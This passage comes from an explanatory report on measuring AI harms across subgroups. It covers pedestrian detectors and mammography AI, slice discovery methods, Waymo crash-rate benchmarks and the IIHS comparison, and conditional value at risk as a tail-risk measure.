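Structured regression was tested on repeated samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, for which the true group rates could be calculated. It was much more accurate than estimating each group's rate separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Two simpler pooling methods were about as accurate.

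Pooling gives better estimates on average across groups, but it can make the estimate for an unusual group worse, because it assumes that a small group resembles related groups unless its own data are strong enough to show otherwise. If the six people in the example did face a 50% error rate, the estimate of 23% would be less than half the true rate. The pattern in the race and gender table is especially hard for pooling to capture, because neither attribute predicts anything by itself. Only the combination terms matter there, and with few cases the penalty would tend to shrink them toward zero.

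Breaking the rate down by group can't make up for too little data. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of high-risk patients the model missed, but they attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as proof that the groups fared equally.

### Pedestrian detection

Tests of pedestrian detectors show that they miss children much more often than adults, while the evidence for a gap by skin tone is much less certain. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled thousands of pedestrians by age and gender in four collections of street photographs, then ran eight detectors from the research literature on the photographs. In the first version of the paper, the detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults on average. Their miss rate was also 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned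 pedestrians than for light-skinned ones.

The average skin-tone gap hid large differences between detectors. Two had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The gaps for the other six ranged from 3.4 points against dark-skinned pedestrians to 2.7 points in their favour, with a mean close to zero. In the final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average skin-tone gap is only 0.44 points. The age gap is about the same as before, with the detectors missing 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The earlier skin-tone figure still appears, for example, in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

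The result for children is fairly reliable even though the photographs contained only 591 of them, because misses are so common. All eight detectors did worse on children. It is less clear whether darkness widens the gap. In the first version, the gap grew from 22 points by day to 27 at night, but the night figure is based on about 70 children, so an increase of that size could easily be due to chance.

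Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children because they appear smaller in the image. If so, the group at risk is pedestrians who look small, including distant adults. A car also takes many images of the same person and may have other sensors, so a miss in one photograph doesn't necessarily cause a collision.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, grouping the pedestrians by posture, viewing angle and which joints were hidden. The detectors tended to do worse on people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, and on people standing with their legs together. Hidden legs reduced detection more than a hidden head did. For the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, the overall miss rate at a medium confidence setting was 8.1%, and a hidden right knee raised the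 miss rate by 9.6 percentage points.

With so many pedestrians, even trivial differences pass a significance test, which is the opposite of the problem with small groups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also reported the size of each gap, using a measure that doesn't depend on the number of cases.

In this study, anyone who chose the detector with the lowest overall miss rate, Cascade R-CNN, would also have chosen the one with the smallest gaps on every attribute.

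### Medical AI by patient group

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that a mammography AI served any group badly. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, tested the same AI as Warren's team on past scans from 115,973 women. They followed the women's records for 39 months, so the cancers included some that no human reader had spotted at the time. The AI caught 54.1% of all the cancers, and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The team saw no notable differences between the AI and the reader across age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density.

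The AI failed the team's test in two groups. The test required it to be no more than 5 points worse than the reader at catching cancers. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's detection rate was 4.8 points lower, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. But only 1.7% of the women in the study had cancer, so this group probably had about 20 cancers, and a single one could account for the gap. Among women in the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI did 7 points better but still failed because the interval was so wide. Both failures show mainly that the groups had too few cancers to tell whether the AI was more than 5 points worse.

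Warren and colleagues had the same difficulty. They had fewer than 300 cancers in 25 of their 29 subgroups and didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. Using the AI as second reader appeared to lower detection by 5.7 percentage points for women scanned on Siemens machines, but that is two cancers out of 35. The two studies also appear to include the same women from two screening centres, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

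Kelly's team found a clearer disparity that a breakdown by manufacturer alone would have missed. The AI performed consistently across three manufacturers' scanners, but on those made by one of them, Hologic, it recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. The difference is unlikely to be noise, because the smaller group had 4,692 women and recalls are far more common than cancers.

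Gaps between groups can also be large where there is plenty of data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports on a chest X-ray model that wrongly classified some patients as healthy. This error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, with more than 25,000 in each group.

Evaluators can't tell from a gap like that alone what caused it, though patients whose illness the model misses face the same risk whatever the cause. Older and younger patients have different diseases, and hospitals may X-ray them for different reasons. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across groups is also an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect existing disparities. If the data also over-represent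 some kinds of patient, evaluators need explicit assumptions about how that happened before they can interpret the comparison.

### Searching for groups that nobody named

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking through the errors and recognizing a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such groups of images automatically. They sorted the images into clusters based on the model's internal representation of each one, then compared the cluster with many errors to the one with few. This worked well for collapsed lungs. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the images had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It barely worked on a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays. The team already knew that the model did unusually well on images with metal implants, but these made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

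*HiBug2* (2025) describes two strategies used by later tools, known as *slice discovery* methods. Some tools cluster the failures and then have a person or a captioning model identify what those in each cluster have in common, but a cluster may have no intelligible description. Others tag every image with attributes, such as "night" or "wet road", and then look for combinations with many errors. These groups are easier to understand, but the tags may be wrong and the number of combinations grows very quickly as attributes are added.

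Clustering can also miss the cause of errors when it relies on the model's own representations. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner produces an image. If such a difference causes errors anyway, the representations may contain little information about it.

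Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, even when the groups are simple combinations of known attributes. No efficient method is likely to succeed every time, although ordinary machine-learning methods often do well enough in practice. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst outcomes regardless of who suffers them, which avoids the search but doesn't identify the group.

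Published success rates for these tools probably overstate how well they work. Researchers usually test them on known failures, and *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that most of the benchmarks use whole-image classification and simplified false cues. The scoring in *CB-SLICE* (2026) prioritizes whether each group a tool finds contains a single kind of failure. This helps developers fix the problem, but a tool could score well while finding only a small part of the affected population.

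A search through thousands of possible groups will also turn up some that look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) proposes comparing the candidates with decoys, artificial controls that indicate how strong a pattern the search would find in noise. It treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses that evaluators should then check separately. For a rare harm, that check can require as much new data as the original test, because evaluators must observe enough further harms in the group to measure its rate.

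## Driverless car crash records, in total and in detail

Waymo's driverless taxis probably have the best-documented safety record of any AI system in public use, which makes them a good test of whether a low average hides something. Waymo publishes downloadable data on its crashes, its mileage by location and its comparison with human drivers. The latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the car. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 82% fewer with any injury. That works out to 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and roughly 180 injury crashes where they would have had about 1,020. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles.

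These percentages have barely changed as the fleet has grown. An earlier release by Waymo (2026), covering 170 million miles, reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026), covering 220 million, reported 94%. Both reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes. But each release pools every mile since the service began, so a recent rise in crash rates would show up slowly. About 50 million of the miles were driven from April to June 2026. If the injury crash rate had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

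### By city, crash type and road user

The table gives crashes with any injury per million miles, through June 2026:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

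Waymo has a lower rate than the human benchmark in every city. Most of the variation in the last column comes from the benchmark, which differs more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's rate differs less than twofold. The improvement is largest in San Francisco, even though Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile there than in Phoenix.

Los Angeles shows the smallest improvement and the highest Waymo rate. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in the city had tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell. Waymo has had no serious-injury crash there in 67 million miles, when about ten would be expected from the benchmark. It has had none in Atlanta either, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven there. A fleet only as safe as human drivers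 would have a 15% chance of recording none, so the "100% fewer" that Waymo lists for Atlanta is weak evidence that it is safer there.

The gain is also uneven across types of crash. Waymo's method, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues described in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorts crashes into eleven groups. For crashes with any injury, the current counts are:

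| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Lateral (such as sideswipes) | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
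| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

None of these crash types was more common than in the human benchmark. The same is true of crashes in which an airbag went off, although the differences for head-on crashes (9 against an expected 13) and secondary crashes (19 against an expected 30) could be due to chance.

Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. This is probably because a driverless car has more control over hitting the vehicle in front than over being hit from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators of driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

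The total for a group could still hide a problem within it. For example, the pedestrian count doesn't separate children from adults, and the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children much more often than adults. Federal investigators have opened a case on a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. But the total limits how bad a hidden problem can be. Even if all seven injury crashes with pedestrians had involved children, Waymo's rate for children would exceed the human one only if children accounted for fewer than 7 of the 93 crashes expected of human drivers.

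### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

All these percentages depend on the human benchmark, which is an estimate. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison. It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

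The next step adjusts for location. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, so Waymo divides each city into small areas and calculates

B = Σ w_a h_a

Here h_a is the human crash rate in area a, w_a is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, and B is the benchmark. Using Waymo's shares for both sides removes the mix shift between areas, but not between times of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo drives an unusually large share of its miles then, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. If it drives an unusually small share then, the benchmark is too high and overstates the advantage.

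Waymo also corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The federal estimate is that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded benchmark rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, which assumes at least one injured person in each of the 841 injury crashes it estimates it prevented. Without the correction, that estimate would be about 510 crashes. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities, so a national figure may not fit all of them. But the overall finding doesn't depend on the 32% estimate, because Waymo makes no such correction to the benchmarks for airbag and serious-injury crashes, where the reductions are just as large or larger.

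### Which driver and which car

Average human driving includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it far too low a bar. In an earlier study described by Scanlon and colleagues, Goodall estimated that "model" drivers, who are sober, rested, attentive and cautious, crash at two-thirds the rate of drivers overall. If that ratio holds for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, Waymo's 82% advantage would shrink to roughly 73% against a model driver.

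Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety. It also says nobody has good data on how many miles unimpaired drivers cover. It does test its software against an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulations. Waymo adds that its comparison with the average isn't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, which it decides before releasing software.

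The choice of comparison vehicles seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles. Compared with only the newest of those vehicles, which have better safety technology, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

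Human taxi and ride-hailing drivers might be the most natural comparison for robotaxis, since robotaxi trips often replace theirs. Two studies from 2024 used the crash reports that ride-hailing companies file in California. Scanlon and colleagues object that those reports follow no common standard, probably miss many minor crashes and don't record how severe each crash was. Waymo says no public source has the crash and mileage data needed to compare robotaxis with these drivers properly.

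### The insurers' study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used Waymo's mileage figures to make a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. Federal rules during the study period required companies to report any physical contact, however slight, while human drivers often don't report even substantial damage. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human crash rate, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed the minor crashes from the driverless count.

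They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that did not happen on a public road, weren't really crashes, or occurred while a human was driving, and two more that were inadequately described. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous company name. The answer was yes for 80 and maybe for 79. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles of driving.

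The judgments are subjective, but a check against the federal records supported them. Police involvement appeared in the records for 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The study counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo. With only the 25 definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

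The Austin figure comes from two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate in Austin could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

San Francisco is harder to explain, because it has the second-worst result in the IIHS study and the best in Waymo's. Part of the reason is that Waymo operated roughly within San Francisco itself during the study period, while the human figures cover a wider region that includes Oakland. Streetsblog USA suggests that the result may also reflect inconsistencies in what gets reported, and the study's figures support this. Injury crashes made up 53% of the human crashes on record around San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect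 if Californian police recorded fewer minor crashes. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reports, at $300 against California's $1,000. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate around San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, though that comparison includes only five Waymo crashes.

The difference between the two overall figures, 68% and 82%, also shrinks when both measure the same outcome. The 68% covers all crashes worth reporting, most of which injured nobody. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own earlier analysis, which had found 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles.

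The agreement is less exact than it looks because only the ratios match. Waymo's current injury rates, for itself and for human drivers, are both about two and a half times as high as those in the IIHS study. The federal records also lack injury severity, including whether anyone was hurt, for seven of the 64 Waymo crashes. If all seven involved injuries, the IIHS reduction would be about 72%. Either way, two methods with different weaknesses both show a large reduction.

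The only other result in the study that was worse for Waymo than for human drivers was its rate of crashes with cyclists. That rate was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The federal rules also required reports of any incident involving a cyclist, so very minor ones are more likely to appear in Waymo's data than in the human data. Waymo's later data show no sign of a problem, with 9 injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65.

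### Empty cars and extra traffic

A driverless car often travels with nobody in it, which reduces injuries without making the driving better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside.

Across operators, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of the more serious human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. But occupied cars may also take different routes at different times than empty ones, so this adjustment could introduce its own bias.

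Waymo points out that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Empty seats therefore can't explain the 82% reduction in airbag crashes, which is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

Teoh and colleagues raise a related concern, that robotaxis could add traffic and so cancel some of the benefit. Waymo answers that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but that doesn't follow from its figures. At 18% of the human injury rate, about 5.6 Waymo miles carry the same expected number of injury crashes as one human-driven mile, so the service could replace human driving with several times as many miles and still reduce crashes. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey removes no human driving, so it adds some crash risk however safe the car is.

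### Comparing crashes with other crashes

The best-known claim that driverless cars do worse in particular conditions comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They matched each of 548 self-driving car crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles in the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, and at a similar time and day of the week. They then estimated which features were more common in the self-driving crashes. Most features were less common, including rain (odds ratio 0.34) and side-impact collisions (0.17). The two that were more common were turning (1.98) and dawn or dusk (5.25).

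Abdel-Aty and Ding concluded that self-driving cars are generally safer than human drivers but more likely to crash at dawn or dusk and when turning. Their method can't establish either claim because the data include only crashes, so it shows how the mix of crashes differs but not how often crashes happen. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 5 of them at dusk, and self-driving cars covering the same miles at the same hours have 20 crashes, 2 of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 2 to 18 for the self-driving cars and 5 to 95 for the human drivers, which gives an odds ratio of 2.1. Yet the self-driving cars had 60% fewer crashes at dusk, and the odds ratio is above 1 only because they had 81% fewer crashes at other times.

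The dawn and dusk figure is also based on few cases. In the full collection of 2,100 crashes, which includes driver-assistance systems, only 3.5% of automated-vehicle crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human ones. If the share was similar among the 548 matched crashes, the finding depends on about 19 of them. Its 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 10.8. Matching by time of day makes the estimate more fragile, because only sets of crashes with similar hours but different lighting contribute to it. It could therefore be sensitive to how companies and police officers each decide what counts as dusk. A second model, fitted to the full data, also linked dawn or dusk with automated vehicles, but it too compared only crashes.

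Later data don't support the concern about turning. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and IIHS found 61% fewer side-on and angled crashes per mile. Jang, who also compared crashes only with other crashes, found that the share in which one car turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A language model sorted the crashes by type, and its accuracy on this type can't be checked directly, but it would have had to miss more than half of the turning crashes to account for the gap. Jang cautions that the two studies don't contradict each other outright, because they define turning differently.

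The concern about dawn and dusk remains open because nobody has published a crash rate per mile for those hours, which IIHS grouped with daylight. Suppose the odds ratio of 5.25 applied exactly to Waymo, 4.9% of human crashes happen at dawn or dusk, and Waymo and human drivers cover the same share of their miles at those hours. If Waymo's overall reduction in crashes were 82%, it would still have about 22% fewer crashes than human drivers at dawn and dusk. If the reduction were 68%, as IIHS found for a broader class of crashes, it would have about 39% more. An average advantage of that size could hide a problem at those hours, although the evidence for such a problem is poor.

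In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of those involving human drivers. The cars may do less well at night, or people may simply take more taxis then.

Jang's study also shows how a comparison among crashes can produce a false alarm. One common definition of a serious crash includes any crash after which a vehicle was towed. Under that definition, backing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. This was because operators send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the driverless car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes qualified as serious.

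### What crash records leave out

A driverless car can put people at risk without hitting anything, for example by passing a stopped school bus, and crash records omit such events unless a collision follows. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which its car may have played a part but nothing touched it, such as when another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a wall. Waymo has a sound reason for this, since police records don't count untouched vehicles in human drivers' crashes either, but as a result neither rate includes this kind of harm.

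The larger gap in the data is that companies other than Waymo did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Of the 159 crashes that IIHS thought people might have reported, Cruise had 50, Zoox 10 and other companies another 10. Cruise had no human driver in the car in 41 of its crashes, but it is unknown whether that was many or few for the distance driven. The company stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to companies other than Waymo, or to cities where Waymo does not yet operate. They recommend that the government require every operator to report its miles by month and location, and to say whether a human was supervising.

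## Conditional value at risk: the average of the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss across the worst share of cases, α. With α = 0.1, an evaluator ranks all the cases by loss and averages the worst 10%. This requires only a list of losses, whereas breaking down a harm rate requires a list of groups or situations. The measure comes from finance, where the cases are possible returns on an investment, but they can also be car trips, conversations or patients.

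### Definition and a worked example

CVaR builds on a simpler measure, *value at risk* (VaR), which is the lowest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(L) = min { x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α }

Here L is the loss in a randomly chosen case and x is a possible threshold. CVaR averages VaR over the whole tail:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_t(L) dt

As t rises from 0 to α, VaR_t falls from the largest loss to the smallest loss in the worst share α of cases. The integral adds up these losses, and dividing by α gives their average.

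*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example from training simulated robots, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose 90 out of 100 episodes have no safety violations and the other 10 have 100 each. The mean is (90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10 violations per episode. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean over the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100. If the safety limit is 25 violations per episode, the robot's overall mean is well within it, but its mean in the worst 10% of episodes is four times the limit.

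There is another way to calculate CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced:

CVaR_α(L) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[(L − η)₊] }

In this formula, η is a trial threshold, (L − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds it (or zero if it doesn't), and E is the average over all cases. In the robot example, η = 0 gives 0 + 10/0.1 = 100. Setting η = 50 also gives 50 + 5/0.1 = 100, while η = 120 gives 120 and η = −10 gives 190. The minimum is 100, and every threshold from 0 to 100 gives this value. The lowest of those thresholds is VaR, which is 0 here because 90% of the episodes have zero loss.

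This formula doesn't require finding VaR first. The expression in braces is also convex in η, meaning it has no false minima where a computer could get stuck, so training algorithms often use it.

CVaR is sometimes described as the average of all losses at or above VaR. That is correct if losses vary continuously, as Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in 1999, but it can be far off when many cases tie. In the robot example, this calculation would average all 100 episodes and give 10. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the measure to losses that come in discrete steps. Many of these papers label the tail by the share of cases below it, so they write 0.9 for the worst 10%.

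### Why CVaR is usually preferred to value at risk

VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes in it are. If the ten costly episodes each had a cost of 1,000,000 instead of 100, VaR at α = 0.1 would still be 0, while CVaR would rise to 1,000,000.

The VaR of combined risks can also be larger than the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a company runs delivery robots in two cities, and each city independently has a 6% chance per month of an accident costing $100,000. At α = 0.1, VaR is zero in each city, because the chance of an accident is below 10%. But the chance of at least one accident across both cities is 11.6%, so VaR for the whole company is $100,000. The company could therefore report a VaR of zero by measuring each city separately. CVaR is $60,000 for each city and $103,600 for the two combined, which is less than the $120,000 sum.

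Mathematicians call a risk measure *coherent* if it meets a few conditions that rule out such behaviour. Apart from a technical condition about limits, these are:

- If one system's loss is at least as large as another's in every case, its measured risk is at least as large too.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.
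- The risk of two systems together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR meets all of these conditions, while VaR fails the last. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) points out that the last condition also matters when comparing groups. Without it, an evaluator could lower the measured risk just by dividing the population into smaller groups.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* notes that risk measures such as CVaR, unlike expected values, don't add up across the parts of a system. So a regulator who knew each city's CVaR couldn't use those figures alone to work out the company's CVaR or the total harm.

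### A limit on the harm to any large group

CVaR is also the worst average that someone could obtain by giving some cases more weight than others, up to a cap. For n equally weighted cases, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write this as

CVaR_α = max Σ w_i L_i, where Σ w_i = 1 and 0 ≤ w_i ≤ 1/(αn)

Here L_i is the loss in case i and w_i is its weight. In an ordinary average, each weight is 1/n, so the cap lets any case count for up to 1/α times as much as usual. In the robot example, the ordinary weight is 1/100 and the cap is 1/10. The weighted average loss is largest when each of the ten highest-loss episodes gets a weight of 1/10 and the rest get zero, which again gives 100.

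This *dual form* guarantees that a group's average loss can't exceed CVaR if the group makes up at least a share α of the cases. For a group with share s, the average loss gives each member a weight of 1/(sn) and every other case a weight of zero. Since s is at least α, these weights are within the cap, so the group's average is one of the weighted averages whose maximum is CVaR.

The guarantee covers every group of that size, including combinations of age, race and location that nobody has thought to check. Calculating CVaR takes only a sorted list of losses, so nobody has to search for the worst-treated group. But the limit can be very loose, because the members of the group that determines it may have nothing in common except that they were harmed.

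### Rare yes-or-no harms

That weakness is at its worst when each case either involves harm or doesn't. If the probability of harm is p, and p is below α, the worst share α contains all the harmed cases plus enough unharmed ones to fill it up. Counting each harm as 1, the average is

CVaR_α = p/α

If p is α or more, every case in the tail involves harm and CVaR is 1. If p is less than α, CVaR is p/α. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. Halving this rate halves CVaR, regardless of who suffers the remaining harms.

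Zhai and colleagues used this result to show that, for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, minimizing the average error rate also minimizes CVaR. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026) derives the same expression from the dual form. The expression is also the highest possible harm rate for a group with a share α of the exposure when only the average is known.

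Accounting for severity doesn't necessarily help. If the fraction of cases with any loss is less than α, they all fit in the tail, and CVaR is expected loss divided by α. Two of the refund agents from earlier both harm 0.2% of requests and have an expected loss of ten cents per request. When harm occurs, the first always loses $50, while the second usually loses $1 but very occasionally loses $49,001. At α = 0.01, CVaR is $10 for both. CVaR can distinguish the agents only if α is smaller than 0.2%. At α = 0.001, it is $50 for the first agent and $99 for the second.

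Most harms in this field occur in far fewer than one in a hundred uses. At the usual values of α, a CVaR calculated over single uses would therefore add nothing to what a safety team already knows from the average.

### Choosing the unit

CVaR can reveal different things depending on what counts as a case. In some of the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming study, each time step in which the robot moves too fast counts as one violation, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. If all 100 episodes in the example run to full length, there are 1,000 violations in 100,000 steps, a rate of 1%. Calculated over steps, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10%, regardless of how the violations are distributed. Calculated over episodes, it is 100 violations per episode if they all fall in ten episodes, and 10 if every episode has ten.

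The same thing happens with groups in the driverless taxi update from earlier, which cut group A's harm rate from 10 to 5 per million trips but raised it from 10 to 40 for group B, who took 5% of the trips. At α = 0.05, the results are as follows:

| Harms per million trips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 10 | 6.75 |
| CVaR over single trips | 200 | 135 |
| CVaR over each trip's risk, given its group | 10 | 40 |

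Over single trips, CVaR is the average divided by 0.05, so it falls by the same third as the average. The last row assigns each trip its group's rate of harm instead of counting it as harmed or unharmed. The worst 5% of trips are then exactly B's, and CVaR quadruples. Both figures are valid upper limits on B's rate after the update, but only the lower one, based on group rates, shows that harm to B has increased.

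Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) argue in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that CVaR over single outcomes is often too pessimistic, because it protects people with a high *observed* loss, which may be due to bad luck, instead of people with a high *expected* loss. For yes-or-no errors, this form of CVaR just gives extra weight to every mistake.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) turns the group version into a testing method. The evaluator picks attributes, such as age and race, estimates the expected loss for each combination of them, and calculates CVaR over those estimates. The attributes can be continuous, and the evaluator doesn't have to set group boundaries in advance. The paper's example is a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied much more across age and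 race together than across either alone.

However, the evaluator still has to record the right attributes. If the taxi company knew only its passengers' gender, and B's trips were split between men and women in the same proportions as A's, the rate for each gender would be 6.75, and so would CVaR. At the other extreme, an evaluator could include so many attributes that each case became unique, which would bring back all the problems of computing CVaR over single outcomes.

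Sometimes it is useful to calculate CVaR over individual people, which doesn't require knowing their attributes. Suppose 5% of a dictation program's users have an accent that it handles badly. An update raises the share of sentences it garbles from 10% to 20% for these users and lowers it from 3% to 1% for everyone else. The average falls from 3.35% to 1.95%. But if each user has dictated 1,000 sentences, the company can measure each user's error rate quite accurately without knowing anyone's accent. CVaR over users at α = 0.05 then rises from about 10% to about 20%.

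This doesn't work for the taxis. A passenger in group B who takes 100 trips a year has only a 0.4% chance of being harmed in that time, so nearly every passenger's record shows no harm, and CVaR over those records is again a rescaled average.

Zhai and colleagues give another example of how much the unit matters. A single model that is right 90% of the time has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1, since the worst tenth of cases are all errors. Suppose a system instead has five such models that make different mistakes, so that at least four are right in every case, and it picks one at random each time. Accuracy is still 90%, so the same number of people get a wrong answer, but nobody faces more than a 20% chance of error, and CVaR over those chances is 0.2. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether sharing the risk matters, and it matters more if each person uses the system many times.

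### Fairness risk measures

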